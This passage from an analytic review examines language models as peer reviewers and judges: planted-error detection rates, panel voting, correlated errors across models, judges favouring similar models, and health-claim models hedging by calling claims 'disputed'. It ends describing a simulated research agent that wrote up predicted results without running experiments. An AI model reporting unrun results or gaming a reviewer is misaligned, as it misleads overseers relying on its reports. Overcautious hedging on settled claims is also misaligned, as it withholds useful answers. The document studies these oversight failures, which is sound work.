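In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each review the same 300 ICLR 2026 papers once, under the same instructions and without web access. They selected 100 papers that the conference chose for talks (called orals), 100 that it accepted as posters and 100 that it rejected, all on matched topics. All three models' training data predated the submission period, so memorisation is unlikely.

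All three models gave accepted papers a higher median score than rejected ones (6 against 4 for GPT and Claude, 8 against 6 for Gemini). The published test statistics fit 100 accepted and 50 rejected papers, not the stated 200 and 100, so the comparison may have used only half the sample. If so, the statistics correspond to AUCs of 0.79 for GPT, 0.75 for Claude, 0.69 for Gemini and 0.92 for the average human score. The human score again did better partly because human scores influenced which papers were accepted.

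The models may also have been helped by revisions made after review. The PDFs showed each paper's decision until the researchers removed it, so the accepted papers were probably final versions that their authors had improved. The rejected papers may not have had the same revisions.

None of the models' median scores distinguished posters from orals. GPT and Claude gave both groups a median of 6, and Gemini gave both 8, while the median of the papers' average human scores rose from 5.33 for posters to 6.5 for orals. The models may not recognise outstanding papers, but there are less damaging explanations. Each model gave a paper one score on a six-step scale, while the human figure averaged several people's scores and could show smaller differences. Human scores also influenced which papers became orals. New human reviewers might have struggled to tell the two groups apart too, since two human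 committees in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment agreed on very few of the papers they picked for talks and spotlights.

The models also used less of the scale than human reviewers, who gave scores from 0 to 10. No model gave any paper a 0 or a 10. Gemini's median score was 8 for both groups, and the only higher score was 10, so it scored no paper above its median. This matters for a pipeline meant to keep only its best few results, because averaging the scores of three such reviewers will produce many near-ties at the top.

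Gemini scored papers significantly higher than GPT and Claude did in every group. It gave 16 rejected papers an 8, a score that GPT and Claude gave to no rejected papers. GPT and Claude were about as strict as the human reviewers on rejected papers and posters, but scored orals lower than the humans did. Changing the model provider could therefore give quite different results in a pipeline with a fixed acceptance threshold.

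Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez grouped the weaknesses listed in the AI and human reviews into 14 themes. Missing comparisons with existing methods came up more often in the AI reviews, while concerns about how much computing a method needs came up more often in the human ones. Reviews from a panel of all three models might therefore include several requests for another baseline but nothing about computing needs.

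## Tests with errors planted in papers

A planted error is a flaw that a tester inserts in a paper, so the tester knows what a reviewer should find. Conference decisions and human scores don't reliably show which flaws a paper has, because the people who made them may have missed some too. If two AI reviewers both miss a planted error, they have made the same mistake. The usual measure is the detection rate, the share of planted errors that a reviewer or panel reports.

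Early tests were small. Liu and Shah planted one technical error in each of 13 computer science papers, and language models found seven, according to the survey *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025). Newer tests plant 100 or more errors, and their detection rates range from about 1% to 96%.

### What a planted error can test

One astrophysics paper used in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* claims a speedup of about 200 times, from 13 hours to 4 minutes. The testers changed 4 minutes to 6. Thirteen hours divided by 200 is 3.9 minutes, so a reviewer can show that the altered sentence is wrong without knowing any astrophysics.

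Natural errors are often harder to catch than planted ones. When a tester edits one sentence, the rest of the paper usually contradicts it, but a researcher who misunderstands a method will probably describe it the same wrong way throughout, which leaves no contradiction to find. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, plant logical contradictions because these give an unambiguous target. *SciReview* uses a harder test, in which experts insert plausible conceptual errors into research texts from their own field and leave out mistakes that a reviewer could look up. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2026) reports the finding in its title, which gives reason to expect lower scores on such errors.

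Language models also helped to write many of the planted errors. This saves effort, but a model is unlikely to plant a mistake that it couldn't detect. The tests may therefore leave out the errors that AI reviewers are most likely to share.

Also, no one knows how often each type of error occurs in real papers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) spread his errors evenly over the categories in a checklist, and he warns that the types AI reviewers miss could be the common ones. Detection rates don't count false alarms, so a reviewer that objected to every sentence would score 100%.

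### Four designs and a wide range of results

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* planted 357 errors in copies of 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints, all posted after the models' training data ended. Each paper had three altered copies and one clean copy, which was used to measure false alarms. An altered copy normally had four errors: a misreported citation, an inconsistent number, a faulty equation and a general problem, such as an abstract that contradicts the results. Each type of error came in three grades of severity. Twelve reviewer systems then read the papers. One of them, the testers' own Skepthical, combines models from three companies with software that checks equations and numbers.

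Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested general-purpose models and two commercial review tools on the papers. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 submissions to ICLR 2026. He tested Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, two open models that can read figures as well as text. Both are well behind the best current models.

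The highest detection rates come from medicine. A team led by Ruslan Rust at the University of Southern California gave 15 models three flawed clinical trial reports that 607 human reviewers had read in a 2008 study. The results are in a medRxiv preprint that has not yet been peer-reviewed. Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report, says that Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors and the human reviewers 27%. An October 2026 test used 200 articles from 20 leading journals.

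| Test | Papers | Lowest detection rate | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, astrophysics | 15 | 1.1% | 70.6% |
| *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, machine learning | 15 | 1.7% | 81.1% |
| Litvak, psychology | 10 | 30% | 71% |
| October 2026 test, leading journals | 200 | 17.0% | 60.5% |
| Alharbi, machine learning, ordinary prompt | 55 | 6% | 18% |
| Rust's team, clinical trials | 3 | over 50% | 96% |

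### Why the rates differ so much

Detection rates depend heavily on the type of error planted. With the same instructions, GPT-5.5 found 79.5% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers and 18.2% of the citation errors. Inconsistent numbers are visible in the paper itself, but catching a misreported citation may require reading the cited work, which a single model without tools can't do. In the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 found 57.8% of the citation errors. The testers attribute the higher rate partly to easier errors and partly to the models' better knowledge of that field. Skepthical, which downloads the cited papers, varied much less, finding 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics and 53.3% in machine learning.

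Litvak had to discard his first set of errors because the models found nearly all of them. He made the test harder by deleting information as well as altering it. In one paper, he removed the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

An error's severity is a poor predictor of how hard it is to find. In the machine-learning papers, the capable reviewers found 71% of the mildest general problems, such as typos, but only 45% of those one grade more severe, such as methods that don't match the results.

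Instructions affect detection about as much as the type of error does. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.1% of the errors in the machine-learning papers when given a one-sentence request for a referee report, and 51.1% when given long, structured instructions. The same change raised the share that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found in the astrophysics papers from 28.8% to 61.0%, with the same tools available. It read the paper and replied when given the short request, but wrote and ran scripts to check the calculations when given the long instructions. In Alharbi's audit, adding one sentence that told the models to cross-check claims raised detection from 12.1% to 22.2%.

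Some of that gain may be specific to the tests. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, a 471-word prompt that did little more than name the four types of planted error produced most of the improvement that the long instructions did. A reviewer of a new result doesn't know in advance which types of error to look for.

The choice of model also makes a large difference. Given the same one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 found 63.9% of the planted errors in the machine-learning papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 43.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.1%. Two small open models trained specifically for reviewing found less than 3%. Differences between model generations probably explain much of the gap between Alharbi's results and those of Rust's team, though the papers and errors also differed.

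Scoring rules can also affect the figures. Alharbi counted an error as found only if the review identified both where it was and what was wrong. A looser rule might give credit for criticising the right passage, which the AI reviewers in Kim and colleagues' study did far more often than they made the same complaint as a human reviewer.

### Marking the reviews

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* used three LLM judges to compare each review with the list of planted errors, and they were unanimous 93.5% of the time. Their votes had correlations of about 0.9, partly because they only had to recognise a listed error in a review. The correlations were 0.32 to 0.58 for the judges that had to decide without a list whether a criticism was valid.

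Even the judges with the list seem to have shared a small bias toward giving credit. One of the testers marked the reviews of a single paper without seeing the panel's verdicts and agreed with the panel on 127 of 132 decisions. In all five disagreements, the panel had credited a detection that the tester rejected. The detection rate for this paper was 34.8% by the panel's verdicts and 31.1% by the tester's. The testers also checked whether judges gave extra credit to reviews by models from their own company and found no sign of it.

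### Were the human reviewers really that bad?

The comparison between 96% and 27% is not quite fair to the human reviewers. Nobody had told them to list every error, so many may have stopped once they found one serious enough to reject the paper, whereas a language model does not stop there. Geekweek reports that Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, made this objection in comments to the journal Science. The models could also draw on current guidelines for clinical trials, which the reviewers in 2008 did not have.

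Stopping early can explain why a reviewer reports only one or two errors, but not why reviewers fairly often report none. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises a trial in which 221 reviewers for a medical journal found an average of two of eight planted weaknesses, and 16% found none. In another trial, 68% of 203 reviewers did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions, a flaw that would normally be reason enough to reject a paper. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw.

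So the true human rate is probably above 27% but seems unlikely to be near 96%. Asking new reviewers to list every error they can find would remove most of the doubt.

The models could also have had an advantage if their training data described the 2008 papers and their errors. That is unlikely to explain much of the result, because the detection rate reached 99% when Rust's team repeated the test on 58 clinical trials published in 2026.

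### False alarms and harshness

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* measured false alarms on the clean copies as the share of a reviewer's definite complaints that the judges found clearly wrong. That share was below 10% for most systems. The measure is lenient because it leaves out vague complaints and doesn't count a complaint as false if the judges couldn't settle it. It also relies on the judges who agreed much less with one another, and no person checked their verdicts.

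Complaints about mathematics were the least reliable. The judges found 30% of them false on astrophysics papers and 67% on machine-learning papers, compared with 3% of general complaints. If a pipeline asks an agent to revise its paper after every objection, the agent could replace correct equations with wrong ones.

Instructions that help a reviewer find more errors can also make it raise more false alarms. On the astrophysics papers, the 471-word prompt raised Claude Opus 4.7's detection rate from 36.7% to 52.5%, but it also raised the rate of false complaints from 1.0% to 19.3%. The long instructions gave about the same detection rate, 53.3%, and only 5.2% of complaints were false.

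Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on his ten papers and found 71 planted errors. The other comments may describe real flaws in the original papers, pointless objections, or a mix of both.

A blunter question gives worse results. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked models whether articles in eight journals from the publisher MDPI contained "clear errors". GPT-OSS 120B answered yes for 58% of humanities articles and for 90% or more in most of the other journals. Gemma 3 27B answered yes for at least 97% in every journal listed. The researchers checked 30 articles and found plausible errors in two, but these were too complex to be sure about. The answers depended much more on the model than on the journal. A yes for one article is almost uninformative when the model answers yes for nearly all of them.

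Harshness varied similarly in the October 2026 test, where the share of articles that each model recommended for major revision or rejection ranged from 17.5% to 100%. A reviewer that did this for every article would send back every flawed paper, whether or not it had found the flaw. Alharbi's two models were very lenient, with average scores between 7.0 and 8.1 out of 10 for every group of papers, including clear rejections that people had scored 3.4 on average.

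These differences carry over to panels, so switching models can change a pipeline's acceptance rate without changing how many errors the panel finds. Comparing each model's score with its own usual score would help, unless the model gives nearly every paper the same score.

### What several reviewers find together

The number of errors that at least one reviewer finds matters more for a panel than each reviewer's detection rate. Only Litvak reports this number directly.

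| Test | Found by at least one reviewer | Missed by all | Do misses coincide more than chance predicts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak | 93% | 7% | Yes |
| *Auditing AI peer reviewers* | Not reported | Not reported | Yes, for most pairs of systems |
| Alharbi, ordinary prompt, text only | Not reported; at most 29% | Not reported; at least 71% | Not reported |
| Rust's team, 2008 papers | At least 96% | At most 4% | Separate rates can't show this |
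| October 2026 test | At least 60.5% | At most 39.5% | Separate rates can't show this |

The limits in the last three rows follow from the individual rates. A panel finds at least as many errors as its best member, and at most the sum of what its members find.

Litvak's results favor mixed panels. The best single system found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, although he did not vary the settings that control how random its answers are. This suggests that a pipeline like the AI Scientist, which collects five reviews from one model, would catch more errors by replacing some of those reviews with another model's than by adding a sixth from the same model.

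But the systems often missed the same errors. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 71, 60 and 42 of the 100 errors. If their misses were unrelated, the three together would be expected to find about 93 (1 − 0.29 × 0.40 × 0.58), but it took all eleven systems on Litvak's leaderboard to find that many. The chance that all eleven would miss a given error would be about 1 in 6,500 if their misses were unrelated, yet they all missed seven of the 100.

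All seven were omissions. From one paper, Litvak deleted the statements about pre-registration (publishing the plan of a study in advance) and about whether the researchers had reported all their measures. Without them, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published the one that worked. No system pointed out that the statements were missing. Luo and colleagues found the same kind of omission in papers by automated research systems. Litvak had no human reviewers for comparison, so it is possible that most people would have missed these omissions too.

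*Auditing AI peer reviewers* reports how closely pairs of reviewers matched on which astrophysics errors they found. The correlations ranged from 0.2 to 0.54 overall, where 0 would mean that two reviewers missed the same errors only as often as chance predicts. Two of the entries pooled three models each, but the benchmark does not include the number of errors the pools found. Its individual verdicts are public, so anyone could calculate these numbers.

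For one pair of reviewers, the published figures are enough to estimate how many errors both missed. Skepthical found 70.6% of the errors and Claude Code, with the long instructions, found 61.0%, with a correlation of 0.27 between their results. That implies that both missed about 17% of the errors, compared with 11% if their misses were unrelated. Adding Claude Code to Skepthical would therefore cut the share of errors missed from 29% to about 17%, a large gain despite the overlap.

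Low error correlation helps much more when the individual reviewers are good. On citation errors, the correlation between these two reviewers' errors was only about 0.04, but together they would still miss about 40% because each misses so many by itself. On numerical errors, where the correlation was just as low, they would miss about 2%.

Skepthical is itself a kind of panel, and its advantage over a single model depends on the comparison. It found 70.6% of the astrophysics errors and 76.7% of the machine-learning errors. GPT-5.5 with the 471-word prompt found 68.9% and 76.1%, which is too close to show which system detects more. However, 17% to 21% of GPT-5.5's definite complaints were false, compared with 3% to 4% of Skepthical's. In this comparison, the extra models and software seem to have reduced false alarms more than they increased detections.

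A panel of weak reviewers can catch few errors. Alharbi's two models, reading text without figures, found 11% and 18% of the errors under the ordinary prompt, so one review from each could find at most 29% in total, and only if they never found the same error. Neither model found any of the cases in which he had reversed the direction of an effect, such as changing "accuracy improves with depth" to the opposite. He suggests that combining different models may still beat either one alone, but he did not test this.

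He did test a meta-review, in which Qwen2.5-VL read each pair of reviews along with the paper and decided whether to accept it. Its decisions matched the conference's 60.6% of the time, exactly as often as a rule that accepted any paper with an average score of at least 6.

### Pooling findings or voting on them

In December 2026, GitHub published a comparison of AI code review by one model and by two at the same cost. Two models together caught 66.2% of critical bugs, while the best single-model setup caught 61.3%, so the pair missed about one-eighth fewer. GitHub sells AI code review and these are its own figures, but the comparison is more useful than most because it holds cost equal. A panel usually gets more computing power than the single reviewer it is compared with. Skepthical, for example, cost $2.41 per paper, while a single model with the long instructions cost $0.55.

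A pipeline gets this benefit only if it keeps findings that a single reviewer makes, and a majority vote would discard many of those. In the machine-learning papers, three models found 63.9%, 43.9% and 11.1% of the errors. If their misses were unrelated, 82% of the errors would be found by at least one model, but only 34% by two or more. A pipeline that acted only on majority findings would catch far fewer errors than GPT-5.5 alone.

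The vote would catch fewer errors than GPT-5.5 alone, however the models' misses overlapped. Any finding with two votes needs one from Claude or Gemini, and those two together found at most 55% of the errors. Errors that only GPT-5.5 found would be discarded.

Voting removes false alarms unless the reviewers all make the same ones. But GPT-5.5 made only 12 clearly false complaints on the 15 clean machine-learning papers. Losing at least nine percentage points of detection to remove them would be too much in a stage meant to catch errors. Voting would make more sense for a model that reports clear errors in 99% of articles, but such a model probably doesn't belong on the panel.

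The alternative to voting is to check each finding that only one reviewer reports. In code review, a pipeline can write a test that fails if the bug is real. In a paper, it can recalculate a number or open a cited source. Skepthical does much of this, but its numerical check still begins with a vote. Two models list the numbers worth checking, and the software recalculates only those on both lists. The testers found that the errors this check missed were mostly in statements it had never selected. Checking everything on either list would take more computing, but the recalculation itself is ordinary code and takes almost none.

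## Why different models make the same mistakes

A pipeline that uses several models as reviewers, instead of running one model several times, relies on the models making different mistakes. Different companies train the models in different ways, so it is reasonable to hope that when one makes a mistake, the others will outvote it. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed a panel of smaller models from different families when most evaluations used a single large LLM judge such as GPT-4. Across three kinds of judging task and six datasets, the panel outperformed a single large judge, was less biased toward its own members' output and cost less than a seventh as much.

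This result supports using cheap panels, but a panel can beat one expensive judge even if its members share many errors. Kohli ran a harder test, comparing a panel of nine leading models with its own best member at judging whether one statement follows from another. The panel's accuracy was 8 to 22 percentage points lower than independent votes would have achieved, and the best single judge matched or beat the panel in every condition. Better methods of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct answers.

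A panel still has one advantage when nobody knows which judge is best, because it avoids relying entirely on a bad one. Finding the best judge requires testing the judges against known answers, and a pipeline may have no such answers for the kind of work it reviews.

### Measuring overlap beyond accuracy

Even with unrelated errors, two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. An existing measure called error consistency therefore counts only the agreement above that level:

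error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Error consistency is 0 if two models' errors are unrelated and 1 if they miss exactly the same questions. But it counts the models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if they give different wrong answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) changed this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their measure, CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), uses the same formula but defines observed and chance agreement differently.

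For observed agreement, CAPA takes the probability each model gives to an option, multiplies the two, and adds up the products over all the options. If one model gives option A 70% and option B 30%, and the other gives them 60% and 40%, their agreement on that question is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. Averaging over all the questions gives the observed agreement. If a and b are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and every question has k options, then

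chance agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) / (k − 1)

The second term is the chance that two wrong models happen to pick the same wrong option.

Suppose two models answer 100 four-option questions. Both are certain of every answer, and each gets 90 right. Their chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 / 3, or about 0.813. The table shows three ways their errors could overlap.

| Questions both models miss | Their wrong answers on those questions | Same answer overall | Error consistency | CAPA |
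|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Always different | 85% | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 5 | Always the same | 90% | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| 10 | Always the same | 100% | 1 | 1 |

Error consistency can't distinguish reviewers who give the same wrong answer from reviewers who give different wrong answers. The difference matters for a panel because when reviewers give the same wrong answer, there is no disagreement to show that something needs checking.

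CAPA measures how much models' errors overlap, but not what causes the overlap. Its chance level assumes that independent models miss questions at random and choose evenly among the wrong options. Real questions vary in difficulty, and some have one particularly tempting wrong answer, so even two people who studied from different books would probably score above zero.

### Judges that favour similar models

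Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether LLM judges favour models that make mistakes similar to their own. They gave 39 models 8,707 difficult questions, once with multiple-choice options and once without. The multiple-choice answers showed how similar each model was to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-form answers right or wrong without an answer key.

One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, at 51% against 41%. Across all the judges, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it received averaged 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models resemble accurate judges and deserve high scores. With accuracy held constant, the correlations were between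 0.35 and 0.65, and all were still statistically significant.

The problem of self-preference also extends to models similar to the judge. A pipeline can assign a different model to review a paper, but that reviewer may still accept a mistaken claim because it makes the same error as the model that wrote the paper.

The same team then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after CAPA adjusted for accuracy. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so the trend doesn't seem to result from better models missing only hard questions.

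### How often two models give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure. (This is a different team from the Kim and colleagues who compared reviewers of journal papers.) They calculated how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. Their data came from two public leaderboards, Stanford's Helm and one run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

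| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

Models from the same company shared more errors, but the difference was small, at about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than company: according to the fitted statistical model, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would agree on wrong answers about 13 points more often than two average ones. The same calculation gives only about 5 points on Hugging Face. Replacing a weak reviewer with a strong one from another company should therefore make a panel more accurate, but also make its members' remaining errors more alike.

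Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee that the models differ. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A panel that included both could have counted nearly the same judge twice.

Kim, Garg and colleagues also used individual models as judges, grading the other models' answers against the judge's own. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it marked some of their correct answers wrong. A reviewer weaker than the model that wrote a paper could therefore miss errors and also object to parts that are right.

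### Whether newer models still share errors

Both 2025 studies tested models that are now old, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, mostly on multiple-choice questions. Kohli's 2026 result shows that the problem persisted in newer models from seven families. A more recent benchmark, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This doesn't show a rise from 60%, because the subject and the questions were different.

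A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the Colombian questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. The benchmark paper concludes that the models collectively have the knowledge to answer the questions, but that no way of combining their votes recovers the correct answers without an answer key. The 98.4% figure overstates that collective knowledge, because one of 15 models will sometimes be right by luck.

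*Benchmarking the performance of large language models on medical genetics questions* (2026) concludes that the models' error patterns "diverge significantly", but its own significance tests imply the opposite. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro missed 5, 8 and 9 of 233 exam questions. An exact test gives the published p-values of 0.375 and 0.219 if GPT-5.1 shared four of its five errors with Claude and four with Gemini. If the errors were unrelated, each pair would have shared about 0.2 questions on average. The counts are tiny, and models that miss the same question don't always give the same wrong answer, but these results are not evidence that the models err differently.

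Models often disagree on some tasks. Jordanova (2026) asked five leading models to rate 997 claims that users had submitted to a fact-checking platform, on a five-point scale from true to false. The models failed to reach consensus on 63% of the claims. The two most distant verdicts were at least two categories apart on only 23% of the claims, so most disagreements were small. These results show that a panel can produce useful warnings, but not how often the models were wrong when they agreed.

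### A judge built differently

If LLM judges share errors because they all reason in text, a judge that works differently should make different errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this by comparing Jev with three inexpensive LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). Jev is a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, it rated nearly every paper a weak accept or better.

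All four judges read the same criteria and rated the same material, which included essays by language learners, chatbot replies and answers to questions. Seven of the nine datasets used mostly graded scales. From each of these seven, Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 wrong answers in which Jev was most confident. The three LLM judges each gave a verdict on these 84 cases, and 242 of their 252 verdicts (96.0%) matched Jev's wrong answer.

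To see how much of this was chance, the researchers checked how often each LLM judge gave the same wrong score to similar essays. For example, if people gave an essay a 4 for grammar and Jev gave it a 3, they counted how often the judge gave a 3 to other essays that people had rated 4. By this standard, independent judges would have repeated 50.3% of the errors. This is a better baseline than random guessing because if the judges are all harsh graders, they will repeat many of Jev's errors even when they judge independently.

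Confident errors are an extreme sample, but across all of Jev's errors, the LLM judges still repeated more than expected, by 19 to 34 percentage points on six datasets. On the learner essays, the excess was only 9 points, and the judges' shared harshness explained most of the repeated errors.

More expensive models from the same three companies did almost no better, repeating 94.8% of the confident errors when 52.0% was expected. The result was slightly weaker for a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider. The three inexpensive LLM judges repeated 86.5% of its confident errors, when 47.9% was expected.

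Rao and Callison-Burch also combined the judges. A jury that took the median verdict never significantly outperformed the most accurate single judge. They then simulated a cascade, in which the classifier keeps the verdicts it is confident about and sends the rest to an LLM judge. With the inexpensive LLM judges, the cascade gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when they chose the confidence threshold using the correct answers. A cascade improves on its LLM judge only where the classifier is right and the LLM is wrong, which was rare with Jev. The cascade did save money on most datasets.

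These tests did not include any company's most powerful model, and none of the graded texts was longer than 1,114 words. Judges with different designs can clearly make the same errors, though they might share fewer on a full paper, where one can notice a detail that another misses.

### Unanimous errors on health claims

Researchers at the Higher School of Economics in St Petersburg tested whether people can trust a medical verdict when several chatbots agree on it. The study appeared in Scientific Reports, and a Russian news article from Naked Science, *Ученые из России обнаружили систематические ошибки ИИ при проверке медицинской информации*, describes the results. Ten models classified 108 health claims as true, false or disputed. The claims, which medical specialists helped to label, covered vaccination, genetically modified food, fitness, alternative medicine and vitamins. The researchers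 collected about 90,000 verdicts by repeating the test in two languages, with four sets of instructions and different randomness settings.

The three strongest models agreed on 90 of the 108 claims, and 31% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. A vote of three models was wrong on 32.4% of all the claims, about the same as one stable model. If these were the same three models, their unanimous verdicts were hardly more reliable than their votes overall.

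Most of these errors were overly cautious answers, though. The models answered "disputed" almost 60% of the time, but only 26% of the claims had that label. Dmitry Beskromny, the founder of a communications agency, says in the Russian magazine Эксперт that in 26 of the 28 wrong unanimous verdicts, the models called a true or false claim disputed. One such claim was that rosehip tea raises blood sugar. The specialists labelled it false, but the models called it disputed because someone might add sugar or honey.

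Excessive caution is less dangerous than confident bad advice, but an error check still fails if every reviewer calls a false claim "disputed", because a pipeline may then keep the claim and add a caveat. The models apparently had much of the knowledge they needed, since they were right 87% to 96% of the time when they chose true or false. Adding a fourth model with the same caution would not have helped, but asking the models to choose true or false for every claim they had called disputed might have.

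### Which explanation fits

Shared errors can have several causes, which need different remedies. The best way to identify a cause is to change one thing and see whether the shared errors disappear.

| Possible cause | What to change as a test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Give the reviewers the missing records | Provide logs, code and search |
| Rubric wording | Rewrite the criteria or add rated examples | Clearer criteria, and different instructions for different reviewers |
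| Faulty reference labels | Have experts recheck the labels without seeing the models' answers | Correct the labels and leave the panel alone |
| Shared training data | Use a model trained on different data | A human expert, or a check that doesn't rely on a model's judgment |
| Similar preference training | Compare versions of one model before and after that training | A reviewer trained to find errors |

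The evidence is strongest for missing information as a cause. Luo and colleagues gave their AI auditor the logs and code, changing nothing else, and it became much more accurate. Missing information can also affect judges of short texts. In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's datasets, one criterion was how a reply used a fact, but some of the conversations contained no fact.

The wording of the grading criteria probably explains some shared errors too. Jev and the three LLM judges all gave lower scores than people did on six of the seven graded datasets. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out. On the learner essays, people gave one of the top two grades 36.3% of the time, while Jev and the LLM judges each did so at most 4.2% of the time. Adding example essays for each grade would test this explanation, but the researchers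 have not tried it.

But the wording of the criteria did not force every model to grade harshly. The Decider read the same criteria and, in its best setting, matched the essay grades 51.0% of the time, compared with 14% to 30% for the LLM judges. The human raters matched one another's grades 51.4% of the time. The Decider may have learned something about grading that the LLM judges had not, but Rao and Callison-Burch have no explanation for its score.

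There is other evidence that the form of a question matters. *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models’ Responses to Preventive Care Queries* (2026) compared models' advice with the official grades of the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel. The models often equivocated or told users to look for more information. They agreed with the panel more often when they had to use its grading scale, which did not allow equivocal answers. This fits the health-claims study, where most of the unanimous errors were verdicts of "disputed".

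Faulty labels can make correct models appear to share an error. Of Jev's 84 most confident errors, 72 came from datasets with several raters per item, and the raters had disagreed on 62 of those. Some of these "errors" may therefore be reasonable judgments on close calls. On another dataset, always giving the same rating, without reading the text, matched the labels 60.0% of the time, more often than Jev or any of the LLM judges did. Several judges can reasonably disagree with a label this uninformative.

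Errors in the answer key are probably most common among the questions that every model misses. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 tested models got wrong. If the models had guessed at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular wrong answer on a typical question. The actual share varied by question and was spread evenly from about 23% to 100%. If all 37 models choose B and the answer key says C, someone should check the key before concluding that the models share a blind spot.

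But faulty labels can't explain why AI reviewers missed the same planted errors more often than chance predicts.

Shared training data is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is mostly circumstantial. Models from different companies with different architectures make the same errors, which suggests a common cause, and overlapping training text is an obvious candidate. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found that using a different architecture may not be enough to make models more diverse. But companies rarely disclose their training data, so outside researchers can't check whether models with more training text in common also share more errors.

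Models can also learn from one another directly. The Decider's published training code uses GPT-5.6 Sol, a close relative of one of the LLM judges in the study, to label artificial examples. Any mistakes in those labels could pass to the Decider, which might account for some of the overlap. However, the Decider's developers don't say how many examples they labelled this way.

Preference training, which teaches models to give answers that people rate highly, may also lead models to make similar errors. The main clue is that Goel and colleagues found a stronger trend toward similar errors in instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training to follow requests, often including preference training. Preference training might also explain why models hedge on health questions, if raters rewarded caution. No study here compares the same judge before and after preference training, which would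 isolate its effect.

It makes sense for a pipeline's operator to start with the causes that are quickest to test. Adding the logs, rewriting the rubric and rechecking a few dozen labels might take a few days, and any of these could remove shared mistakes that seem to come from a deep similarity between the models. If the reviewers still miss the same planted errors, the likely cause is training, which the operator can't change. Adding another leading model is then unlikely to help much, and the money would be better spent on rerunning the experiments or paying an expert to read the paper.

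## AI reviewers judging AI-written papers

In an automated research pipeline, language models usually both write and review the papers. An AI reviewer may then reward features that it would produce itself, such as familiar phrasing or a confident tone, whether or not the science is good. If the author model revises the paper in response to the reviews, the scores can rise because the paper suits the reviewer better, even if the work hasn't improved. Since LLM judges tend to favour models that make similar mistakes, the reviewer may also miss the author model's errors.

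### A simulated cycle of writing and review

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated this cycle with two agents in *LLM-REVal*. The research agent started from the keywords of a real ICLR paper, searched the literature, ranked its ideas, planned an experiment for the best one and wrote a paper in ICLR's format. The agent predicted the results and wrote those up without running the experiment, because running experiments would have taken too long and the models' coding was too weak. DeepSeek-R1 produced the ideas and DeepSeek-V3 did the writing.

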